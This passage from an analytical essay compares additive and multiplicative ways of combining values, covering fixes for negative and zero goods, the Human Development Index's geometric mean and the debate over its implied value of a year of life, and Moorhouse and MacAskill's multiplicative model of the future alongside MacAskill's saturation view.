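| Product, counting anything below 0.1 as 0.1 | 16 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Product, with each zero five units lower | 81 | 70 | 18 | 2 |
| Product of the goods, minus the bads | 16 | 0 | −3 | −7 |
| *x* + *y* + 0.1*xy* | 9.6 | 9 | −0.2 | −5.8 |

All four repairs rank the lives in a sensible order, from best on the left to worst on the right, but they fail in different cases.

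A floor removes negative numbers by raising every value below it to the same level, which ignores how bad things are. With a floor of 0.1, mild pain and agony both count as 0.1, so relieving agony doesn't raise the score unless it brings the person above the floor. The height of the floor can also change which life ranks higher. With a floor of 0.1, a life at (100, 0) scores 10 and beats a life at (3, 3), which scores 9. With a floor of 0.01, the first life scores 1 and loses. Setting the floor therefore requires answering the original question of how bad it is to lack a good.

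Lowering the zero works only if there is a limit to how bad things can get, because each zero has to be below the worst possible value. With each zero five units lower, a life at (−7, −7) becomes (−2, −2) and scores 4, while the better life at (−3, −4) becomes (2, 1) and scores only 2. A very low zero also brings the product close to the linear sum, so the person loses much of the balance that made multiplying attractive.

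Subtracting the bads seems more natural, because pain isn't just a lack of pleasure. We measure pain on its own scale, multiply the goods, and subtract a weighted total of the bads. Then more pain always makes a life worse, and a life can be worse than nothing. Dividing by the bads wouldn't achieve this. If *s* is suffering, *pk*/(1 + *s*) never falls below zero, and it equals zero whenever there are no kittens, so without kittens, a life of agony would tie with a painless one.

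But if we subtract pain from the product, someone has to decide how much pain cancels one unit of the product. If we halve the unit of pleasure, the product doubles while the pain stays the same, so we have to adjust the weight on pain too. Avoiding such adjustments was one of the main arguments for multiplying. Subtraction also leaves painless lives that lack one good tied at zero.

The last formula in the table mixes a sum with a product. It is an example of what Bossert and Peters call a multilinear function, a form they credit to Keeney and Howard Raiffa. A life at (9, 0) keeps most of its value, and the interaction between the goods still favours balance. But large bads can cancel out again, since a life at (−20, −20) scores −40 + 40, or zero. The formula is the same as

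10 × [(1 + 0.1*x*)(1 + 0.1*y*) − 1],

so it works as long as neither amount falls below −10. The Health Utilities Index allows for states worse than death in a similar way.

A curved sum avoids the ties at zero, but negative amounts can cause trouble for it too. They have no real square roots, and though they do have real cube roots, adding those would make each further unit of pain count for less than the one before. Someone who wants to include bads would probably do best to give them separate curves, whether the goods are added or multiplied.

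### The Human Development Index

In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) switched from adding to multiplying in its Human Development Index. The index, which the UNDP has published since 1990, combines scores for health, education and income into one number for each country. It was originally the arithmetic mean of the three scores (their sum divided by three) and became the geometric mean (the cube root of their product).

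If a country scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, its arithmetic mean is 0.70 and its geometric mean is 0.62. Raising the lowest score to 0.4 adds about 0.03 to the arithmetic mean and 0.06 to the geometric mean. Raising one of the high scores to 1 also adds about 0.03 to the arithmetic mean, but only 0.02 to the geometric mean. The geometric mean therefore rises more when the country improves its lowest score than when it improves a high score by the same amount.

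According to *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011), the UNDP made the change because the arithmetic mean treated the three scores as perfect substitutes. A country could offset a lower health score with a higher education score at the same rate, however low its health score was. Ravallion adds that income and health weren't quite perfect substitutes even in the old index, because the income score uses the logarithm of income.

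The UNDP had to choose a minimum level to count as zero for each score. Its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) call these levels "the natural zeros" and give a reason for each.

| Measure | Minimum | Maximum | Reason for the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years | No country had a lower figure in the 20th century |
| Expected years of schooling for children | 0 | 18 | Societies can subsist without formal education |
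| Average years of schooling among adults | 0 | 15 | The same |
| Income per person | $100 | $75,000 | Official figures miss much of what people in the poorest economies produce |

A country's score on each measure is its distance above the minimum, divided by the distance from the minimum to the maximum. Benin, for example, had a life expectancy of 60.8 years in 2023. That is 40.8 years above the minimum, out of a possible 65, so its health score was 0.628. Its scores for education and income were 0.396 and 0.550, and the geometric mean of all three was 0.515.

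The index still uses addition for the education score, which is the arithmetic mean of the scores for children and adults. The UNDP thinks perfect substitution is appropriate here because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are very eager to send every child to school.

These reasons explain why the minimums are convenient, but they don't show that the other goods stop mattering at those minimums. A life expectancy of 20 may be the lowest in modern history, yet people in such a country would surely be better off with more schooling. The reason for the education minimum even counts against multiplying. If societies can subsist without schools, it seems wrong to give every society without them a score of zero, however long and comfortable its people's lives are.

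The choice of minimum can also affect which country comes out ahead. Take two invented countries with the same income score of 0.5.

| Country | Life expectancy | Education score | Index, minimum of 20 years | Index, minimum of 0 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 0.58 | 0.538 | 0.573 |
| B | 75 | 0.40 | 0.553 | 0.561 |

Country B ranks higher with the UNDP's minimum life expectancy, but country A ranks higher if the minimum is zero. Changing the maximum of 85 years wouldn't affect the ranking, because it would scale both countries' health scores by the same factor.

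The UNDP had to deal with missing goods when it adjusted the index for inequality. The adjusted index compares the geometric mean of people's years of schooling with the arithmetic mean. If even one person had no schooling, the geometric mean would be zero, and so would the whole country's score. The UNDP therefore adds one year to everyone's schooling before measuring inequality. For two people with zero and eight years of schooling, this gives an inequality of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a tenth of a year instead would give 0.78.

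UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), released on 1 December, seems to use the same method. Jagran Josh's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), an article on an Indian education website, lists India's life expectancy as 72.5 years, its expected and average years of schooling as 13 and 7.3, and its income per person as $10,332. With the 2025 minimums and maximums, the geometric mean of India's scores is 0.699 and the arithmetic mean is 0.704. The published figure is 0.700, and rounding probably explains the difference from 0.699. The choice of formula therefore makes little difference to the total for a country with fairly balanced scores, but a gap of 0.005 still matters on this index, because the world's score rose by only 0.001 in 2025.

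### What a year of life is worth

An index that combines income with life expectancy implies a money value for a year of life. This is the extra income per person that would keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. Ravallion calculated these values for the 2010 index, using 2008 data.

In the index, a year of life was worth $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, or less than 0.3 per cent of average income. In Liberia it was worth $5.51, or 1.7 per cent. In the richest countries it was worth about $9,000, roughly a tenth of average income. If Zimbabwe adopted a policy that raised everyone's income by 52 cents a year and shortened their lives by a year on average, its score on the index would go up.

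The low dollar figures alone don't discredit the index, because a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. But the gap is much larger than the difference in income. Average income was 460 times as high in the richest country as in the poorest, while a year of life was worth over 17,000 times as much in the index. Ravallion found that the geometric mean lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. Changing the minimums and maximums alone did not cause the large fall.

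We can see why from the formula. In a product, only percentage changes in the scores matter. If life expectancy is *L*, another year raises the health score by a fraction 1/(*L* − 20). If income is *Y*, another dollar raises the income score by a fraction of about 1/(*Y* × ln(*Y*/100)). With the UNDP's current minimums, a year of life is therefore worth

*Y* × ln(*Y*/100) / (*L* − 20)

dollars. As income approaches $100, the logarithm approaches zero, and so does the value of a year of life. Under the arithmetic mean, a year is worth about 10 per cent of income in every country.

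The table gives the value of a year of life under both means, again with the current minimums. The first and last countries are invented.

| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor country | $110 | 50 | $11.20 | $0.35 |
| Benin | $3,806 | 60.8 | $388 | $339 |
| India | $10,332 | 72.5 | $1,052 | $913 |
| Rich country | $70,000 | 83 | $7,129 | $7,279 |

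The two means give similar values except for the very poor country, whose income is just above the minimum. An extra dollar there raises the income score by almost 10 per cent, so the index gives extra income far more weight than extra health. If the minimum were $10 instead of $100, a year of life in that country would be worth $8.79 instead of 35 cents. Ravallion also found that different minimums and maximums would have made the values less sensitive to the switch between means. His criticism therefore applies most strongly to multiplying scores when the zero point is set at a level some countries have almost reached.

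A curved sum would reduce the problem but not remove it. If we averaged the square roots of the three scores, a year of life in the very poor country would be worth $1.98. A country with no schooling would also still get credit for its health and income.

Ravallion criticizes how the new index values schooling as well as health. In a later journal article, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), he argues that it values extra schooling at many times what the schooling adds to people's earnings.

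### The reply from the index's authors

The economists Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi used Ravallion's work to argue that the new formula made Africa look worse than it should. In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez (2010) replied on behalf of the UNDP office that produces the index. He thought the method should be judged by whether it made sense, not by which region it made look worse. The effect on Africa was also small. Its average score was 62.3 per cent of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1 per cent under the old one.

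Rodríguez is right that a low score for some countries doesn't make a formula wrong, but Ravallion's figures raise a different problem about what the index counts as an improvement. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, reports that Rodríguez considered the implied money values irrelevant and even "incorrect" to calculate. Ravallion found this puzzling, since Rodríguez also rejected the old index for assuming constant trade-offs. If trade-offs were reason enough to replace the old formula, the new one should be open to criticism on the same grounds.

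Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi, who all worked on the 2010 report, published a longer defence in 2011. They reviewed two decades of criticism, related the new dispute to it, and explained why they had changed the formula and the indicators. *The human development index*, a response to their article, argues that the new index has several undesirable features, some shared with the old one.

The UNDP's side could also argue that the index describes how countries are doing and isn't a goal for governments to maximize, so nobody is advising Zimbabwe to trade a year of life for 52 cents. This is a fair reply to the policy example, but the index would still rate Zimbabwe as more developed after the trade. Anyone who thinks the trade would leave the country worse off has to reject that rating, even if the index is only meant to describe.

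Ravallion suggested replacing the index with one that the economist Chakravarty had developed. A later paper, *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, concludes that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the UNDP's but rank countries less sensibly. It traces each fault to an axiom and proposes an index without those axioms. So a formula can rank existing countries well and still be a poor guide to what would improve them.

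### Ranking countries and combining values

Rankings of real countries are a weak test of how to combine values, because countries tend to do well or badly on everything. *Review of HDI Critiques and Potential Improvements* (Kovacevic, 2010) lists the high correlation between the components of the Human Development Index among the common criticisms. When the countries where people live longest also have the most schooling and income, almost any formula puts them near the top. Adding and multiplying rank countries most differently when their scores are very uneven, as in a rich country without schools, and there are few such countries to check.

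The index also multiplies national averages rather than the goods in each person's life. Suppose half a country's people are healthy but have no schooling, while the other half are well educated but in poor health. The country could have the same score as one in which everyone has moderate health and some schooling. The UNDP acknowledges a similar limit in the version adjusted for inequality, which doesn't show whether the same people are badly off in several ways. Showing this would require a single survey with all the data about each person, and many countries don't have one.

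Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide whose trade-offs the formula should follow. Adler and Decancq (2021) argue in *Well-Being Measurement* that a measure should rate a person as better off with whichever combination of goods the person prefers, provided the preference is well informed and rational. A planner who gives a higher score to the combination the person likes less is replacing the person's judgment with her own. Adler and Decancq believe this violates the person's autonomy, although they recognise that philosophers disagree about how closely well-being depends on preferences.

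The Human Development Index applies one formula to everyone, so it can't meet this standard. A Zimbabwean who would refuse to give up a year of life for 52 cents has different values from those in the 2010 index, and the UNDP's decision to multiply is no reason for that person to change their values. But because the UNDP publishes its formula and minimums, people can work out what the index implies and compare that with their own values, as Ravallion did.

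## Multiplying within a life, across lives or across a whole future

To combine goods for several people, we can multiply the goods within each life and then add up the results, or add up each good across all the lives and then multiply the totals. The Human Development Index is closer to the second method, because it multiplies national averages.

### Two people and two goods

Suppose two people share 10 units of pleasure and 10 units of knowledge. In the table, (10, 0) means a life with 10 units of pleasure and no knowledge.

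| Arrangement | First life | Second life | Products, added up | Square roots of the products, added up | Product of the world's totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both balanced | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Both one-sided | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Everything in one life | (10, 10) | (0, 0) | 100 | 10 | 100 |

All three formulas multiply, but each gives a different ranking. Adding up the products favours giving everything to one person, because doubling both goods in a life quadruples its value. With square roots, doubling both goods only doubles the value, so sharing and giving everything to one person score the same. With fourth roots, sharing would score about 4.5 and giving everything to one person about 3.2.

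The root matters here, as it did for lotteries, because a sum over lives also depends on the gaps between utilities.

The weighted product from the kitten example is an extreme case. Its exponents add up to 6, so doubling someone's budget multiplies their utility by 64. Two people with $600 each would have a total utility of 10.8 billion, but if one had all $1,200 and the other had nothing, the total would be 345.6 billion. Taking the sixth root of each person's utility removes this bias towards concentration, and a higher root would favour sharing. We chose the exponents to describe how one person divides a budget, and how to divide goods between people is a separate ethical question.

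Multiplying the world's totals treats all three arrangements as equally good. It makes no difference whether one person has both the pleasure and the knowledge or each person has one of them. This is hard to believe in the cases that made multiplying attractive. Moore's unseen masterpiece gains no value from an alert person looking at a wall in another city. For other goods, we may care about the total. Someone might want the world to contain both great mathematics and great music without minding that few people are good at both.

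### Balance without variety

Multiplying within each life balances the listed goods in that life, but it doesn't make lives different from one another. Suppose we have the resources to create a million people and can choose between two designs. People of the first design love opera and number theory, and their lives are each worth 25. People of the second love sailing and Chinese history, and their lives are each worth 24. Both kinds of life contain plenty of pleasure and knowledge.

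A million copies of the first life have a total value of 25 million, while half a million of each have a total of 24.5 million. The proof that fixed weights lead to specialisation applies again, with kinds of life in place of goods, so the best world is a million copies of one person even though each life is well balanced.

Multiplying the world's totals doesn't help either, because it ignores how the goods are spread over lives. Multiplying the numbers of people living each kind of life would give the whole world a value of zero if nobody lived even one of the countless possible kinds.

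### The future as a product of factors

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that the value of humanity's whole future may be the product of many fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future full of happy, free clones would then fall far short of the best one because it would lack diversity. So would a future full of engineered drones who were happy and very different from one another, because they would lack autonomy.

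They measure value by gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. Human extinction with no worthwhile successor counts as 0, and a "best feasible future", which is better than 99.99 per cent of the ways things could go, counts as 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is exactly as good as an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction. They call any future above 0.5 "mostly great".

They mainly ask whether a society could easily miss this target without any obvious disaster. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, with no war and hardly any suffering among animals. This society could still go badly wrong on some question its inhabitants never think about. For example, it might treat digital minds as property, or use up resources too quickly because it cares less about later generations.

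Often there is no safe choice. A society might fill the future with machines that feel bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. Someone who thinks knowledge and friendship are good for their own sake would think almost everything of value was missing. If the society instead chose lives full of striving and understanding, someone who cares only about conscious experience might think it had wasted most of its resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which view is right, but they argue that a mistake about one question could lose most of the value the future might have had.

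Multiplying values gives a shopper a reason to buy some of every good, because the product is zero if any factor is zero. The same property makes value easy to lose. A shopper controls every amount and knows which goods are essential, but a society might not know that one of the factors exists, or might not care about it. The product then falls towards zero, however well the society does on everything else.

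Moorhouse and MacAskill also call total utilitarianism multiplicative. A total utilitarian adds up everyone's wellbeing, and that sum equals the number of beings multiplied by their average wellbeing. A vast future is worth almost nothing if the beings in it have hardly any wellbeing, and a future of blissful beings is worth comparatively little if there are few of them. But a total utilitarian values only one good, total wellbeing, and raising the population or the average are two ways of getting more of it. The example shows that value can be fragile when it is a product, but it gives a pluralist no reason to multiply separate goods such as pleasure and knowledge.

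### Five factors between 0 and 1

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how quickly value can shrink when factors are multiplied. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each averages 1/2, so with five factors the average value of a future is 1/32, or about 0.03. The value is 0.034 at the 75th percentile and 0.48 at the 99.9th.

When factors are multiplied, one bad factor is enough to ruin an otherwise excellent future. A footnote in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* gives the example of six factors with values of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

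The table combines the same five random factors in three ways to show how much of this comes from multiplying. The last column gives the share of futures that are at least half as good as the one at the 99.9th percentile.

| Value of the future | Mean | Median | 75th percentile | 99.9th percentile | At least half as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the factors | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
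| Fifth root of the product | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 41% |
| Average of the factors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 69% |

The product and its fifth root rank all futures identically, but mostly great futures are rare under the product and common under its fifth root. The model's pessimism therefore depends both on making every factor essential and on how much value each shortfall removes, which Moorhouse and MacAskill define in terms of gambles.

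A future in which all five factors are 0.8 has a value of 0.33 under the product and 0.8 under the fifth root. Someone who uses the product should prefer a gamble with a 34 per cent chance of perfection and a 66 per cent chance of extinction to that future, which many people would surely find reckless. Someone who uses the fifth root would prefer the gamble only if the chance of perfection were above 80 per cent.

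Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their view has such consequences. They write that, if it is correct, we should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction rather than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem truly wonderful. They add that taking the gamble may still be wrong, because it would impose the risk on other people.

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer two everyday comparisons in support of the product. One is wealth, which is distributed roughly as if many separate advantages multiplied together. This is evidence about what causes wealth, and causes can multiply even when the things we value don't. The other, more relevant comparison is someone who has good relationships, a comfortable home and satisfying work but suffers from chronic pain or severe depression. They think this person's wellbeing might be much closer to a typical person's than to that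 of someone for whom everything goes well. But a sum could give the same result if it put a large enough weight on severe pain.

### Changing the model's assumptions

The factors in the model are independent, but a society that thinks carefully about one moral question may well think carefully about the others. In the extreme case, all five factors always have the same value, and the average future is worth 1/6 instead of 1/32. About 13 per cent of futures are then at least half as good as the one at the 99.9th percentile, compared with 1.5 per cent when the factors are independent. A mostly great future is therefore much more likely when the factors are strongly correlated, but it is still unlikely.

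Moorhouse and MacAskill have a partial reply. They ask how likely a mostly great future is if nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. Such an effort is one of the most likely reasons for all the factors to be high together, but they leave it to their next essay. Some factors could also work against each other. For instance, a society might allow some suffering because preventing it would restrict people's freedom.

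Letting each factor fall to zero is harder to defend. In the model, a future that completely fails on one factor is no better than extinction. This may be right for happiness, if a world without happiness isn't worth having, but it seems wrong for diversity. A planet of identical people who love their lives and each other may be a disappointment, but few of us would consider it no better than a dead planet. If the worst result on each factor only halved the value of the future, each factor would run from 0.5 to 1. The average future would then be worth 0.24, and none would be worth less than 0.03.

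The floor also rules out futures worse than extinction, although Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss such futures elsewhere in the essay. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this, because multiplying two of them would again give a positive value.

The result also depends on how many factors we list. Suppose we split diversity into diversity of cultures and diversity of minds and treat each as a separate uniform factor. The model now has six factors, and the average value falls from 1/32 to 1/64, though nothing about the future has changed. With ten factors it would be about 0.001. We could prevent this by giving the two new factors smaller exponents, but then someone has to choose the exponents. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe well over a dozen ways a future could go wrong and say their list is far from complete. They give reasons to think each could matter a great deal, but no reason to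 give each a full factor of its own.

The scale may also be misleading. Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited Effective Altruism Forum members to question Moorhouse about the essay series. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, someone on the authors' side conceded that there may be a "missing mood" in describing futures as fractions of the best one. A future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value sounds barren, but our own world with all its harm and pain removed might be such a future, and it could be wonderful.

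### When value is proportional to resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that doesn't rely on the toy model. They consider views that are linear in resources. On these views, each region of space and time contributes to the total value independently of the others, so we could achieve about twice as much value with twice the resources.

On such a view, some arrangement of matter and energy must produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as many times as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this arrangement might be a planet with a long history, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. The reasoning is the same as for the person who buys only kittens, except that the resources are galaxies instead of dollars.

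Multiplying goods inside the arrangement wouldn't stop the repetition. If pleasure, knowledge and friendship all have to be present, the most efficient arrangement will contain all three, and the best future will contain that arrangement over and over.

On a linear view, a society could miss most of the possible value by using too few resources or by using them badly. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, our actions could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible. A society that settled 90 per cent of those galaxies but got only half the possible value from each would reach 45 per cent of the total, just short of mostly great.

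Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all the others, which would make it easy to use resources badly. They point to a survey that asked people to compare the two most intense experiences of their lives. More than half said the most intense was at least twice as intense as the second. This is weak evidence, because people may be poor at putting numbers on their memories and an intense experience isn't always a valuable one. If the best uses weren't so much better, a society could use its resources in many ways and still get most of the value.

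### When value has a ceiling

Someone could avoid the pressure to fill the universe by holding that value has an upper limit. A common-sense utopia around a single star might then already be close to that limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views with an upper limit are still hard to satisfy.

If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, it may make little practical difference. The universe is probably so large that humanity is like Landsburg's small donor, whose gift hardly changes how much good the next dollar does. In that case, the value of what humanity adds is again close to linear in the amount.

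The ceiling might instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. In that case it matters whether we put the good and the bad on separate curves or subtract the bad from the good first. Suppose the curve is *x*/(1 + *x*), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it, and that one unit of bad cancels one unit of good on a linear scale.

| Future | Separate curves | Subtracting first |
|---|---|---|
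| 10 units of good and 1 of bad | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 5 units of good and none of bad | 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

With separate curves, the second future is twice as good as the first, because the first unit of bad removes far more value than the last five units of good add. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying a curve, the first future is better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate curves for good and bad things more natural, but such curves make even a tiny proportion of bad things disastrous. Suppose that one star system of good things provides at least half the maximum value of 1, and that the curve for bad things has the same shape. If a civilisation fills every star system it can reach and does something terrible in just one, the good things add at most 1, while that one system subtracts at least 0.5. The civilisation therefore can't be mostly great, even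 though almost everything in it is good.

Subtracting first avoids this, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a mostly great future would then be fairly easy to reach. But they object that this method would also let a small addition make up for vast misery, which is hard to believe. If a million galaxies of good things exactly cancelled a million galaxies of bad things, the total would be zero, as it is for extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make the whole future mostly great.

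None of these arguments about resources and ceilings involves multiplying several goods together. A reader could reject the toy model, add goods up instead, and still accept that a mostly great future is a narrow target.

### Saturation instead of multiplication

MacAskill has since proposed a way to value variety among lives directly in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on work with Christian Tarsney. The draft begins by comparing two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead excellent lives that are all very different. In Homogeneity, there are just as many people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, and that the question may become practical if people can one day copy digital minds.

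Most theories favour Homogeneity because they accept two principles. The first, Pareto, is that a world is better if it has the same people, some of them are better off and nobody is worse off. The second, Anonymity, is that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing. By Pareto, raising everyone in Variety to the level of the best-off person would improve it. The improved world has the same number of people at each level of wellbeing as Homogeneity, so by Anonymity the two are equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

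Multiplying goods inside each life can't block this proof, because it affects only how we calculate each person's wellbeing. To prefer Variety, we have to consider how similar the lives are as well as how good they are.

MacAskill pictures all possible kinds of experience as a colour wheel in the dark. Each good experience lights up its own spot and the area nearby, and better experiences add more light. As a spot gets brighter, further experiences of the same kind brighten it less, and its brightness has a fixed limit. The value of a world is the total brightness of the wheel, minus a similar total for bad experiences.

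In his toy version, the wheel is a square of nine cells, and light from one kind of experience spreads only to neighbouring cells. Copies of a single experience can light at most six cells, so their value stays below 6, while a varied world can light all nine and approach a value of 9.

To compare this with multiplying, we can take just two kinds of life, A and B, that are too different to light each other's area. Every life has the same wellbeing, and the brightness of each area is *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the number of lives of that kind.

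| World | Sum | Product | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of A | 10 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 9 of A and 1 of B | 10 | 9 | 1.40 |
| 5 of each | 10 | 25 | 1.67 |
| 500 of each | 1,000 | 250,000 | 1.996 |

Both the product and the saturation formula give the highest value to an even mix of 10 lives, but they differ when a kind of life is missing. If we discovered a third kind of life that nobody was living, every product in the table would fall to zero. The saturation values would stay the same, though the highest possible value would rise from 2 to 3.

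The saturation formula is a sum of curves with finite marginal values at zero, so the best world may leave out a kind of life that takes too many resources to create. Someone who wants variety among lives can therefore have it without making any one kind essential.

The curve in the table bends much sooner than MacAskill intends. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, he says that a second copy of a blissful life should add almost as much as the first. In the draft he suggests curves that stay nearly straight until there are enormous numbers of similar lives. In ordinary situations, his view would then give almost the same answers as adding up everyone's wellbeing.

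He also thinks the saturation view makes a near-best future a very narrow target. Even if every life were full of joy and no two were alike, all of them might be recognisably human and leave most of the wheel dark. But missing parts of the wheel lowers the value more gradually than it would under a product. If a future fully lights a tenth of the wheel, and all areas count equally, it gets about a tenth of the possible value instead of dropping to zero.

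### Objections to saturation

A reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that a logarithm would also give diminishing returns, but without a ceiling on brightness. If we used ln(1 + *x*) for each kind of life, five lives of each of two kinds would be exactly as good as 35 lives of one kind, because ln 6 + ln 6 = ln 36. Enough copies of one life could always outweigh a varied world. With MacAskill's ceiling, copies of A alone could never be worth more than 1, while the mixed world is worth 1.67. Anyone who thinks that copies should eventually outweigh variety will prefer the logarithm.

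The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake already has to accept such trades. He adds that most people would prefer a varied life to repeating their best moment forever, even if they would never get bored and each moment of the varied life were slightly less good. If the boundaries between people don't matter much morally, he argues, we should want variety across lives too.

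If all lives are like parts of one life, as this comparison suggests, it is unclear why pleasure and knowledge must belong to the same person to improve each other. The two one-sided lives in the first table would then be as good together as two balanced ones, which some supporters of the comparison will not want to accept. People who care about who has which goods will probably reject the comparison, though they may still value variety for other reasons.

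MacAskill considers problems with very bad worlds to be the strongest argument against his view. If suffering saturates as happiness does, another victim of some kind of torture hardly worsens a world that already contains a huge amount of it, a problem he calls "cheap suffering." If suffering instead adds up without limit, a tiny chance of enough suffering can outweigh any amount of happiness. *The Reified Referent*, a critical reply to the draft, raises a related worry that people who value variety may give up stability and tranquillity by widening the range of experience.

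Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a broader criticism. It accepts that varied lives are better than copies but argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways, as John Stuart Mill thought. On this view, no theorist can map all valuable experiences in advance, because the people who would know what belongs on the map haven't lived yet. MacAskill admits that he chose the map's structure to give the results he wants.

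This criticism applies at least as strongly to the list of factors in *No Easy Eutopia*. The map has one advantage over a list because it puts similar kinds of experience in the same area. Splitting kittens into tabbies and tortoiseshells would therefore change very little on the map, whereas it could change a product completely. But someone still has to decide which experiences are similar and how much each area counts. Mill's argument doesn't settle the choice between Variety and Homogeneity, since we can suppose that people in both worlds have already discovered everything they ever will. MacAskill thinks Variety would still be better, but some of his readers disagree.

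### Lives or experiences

MacAskill also has to decide whether to count experiences or whole lives on the wheel, and he leans towards experiences. Consider again the two people who shared pleasure and knowledge. If pleasure and knowledge are separate areas of the wheel, a total of 10 units in each gives 10/11 + 10/11, or 1.82, whether both people have balanced lives, both have one-sided lives, or one person has everything. So saturation at the level of experiences can ensure variety in the world without ensuring balance in anyone's life, unless enjoying what one knows counts as a further kind of experience.

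If whole lives light up the wheel, we can multiply the goods within each life to find how much light it gives. This would favour lives that are balanced and that differ from one another. But we would sometimes have to help a person with an unusual life instead of a worse-off person whose life resembles many others, even if the unusual person gained less. MacAskill rejects using whole lives mainly for this reason. He also mentions a two-stage version that combines experiences into lives and then lives into a world, with diminishing returns at both stages. It would favour variety within lives as well as between them, but similar lives would still add less, so people with unusual lives could still take priority.
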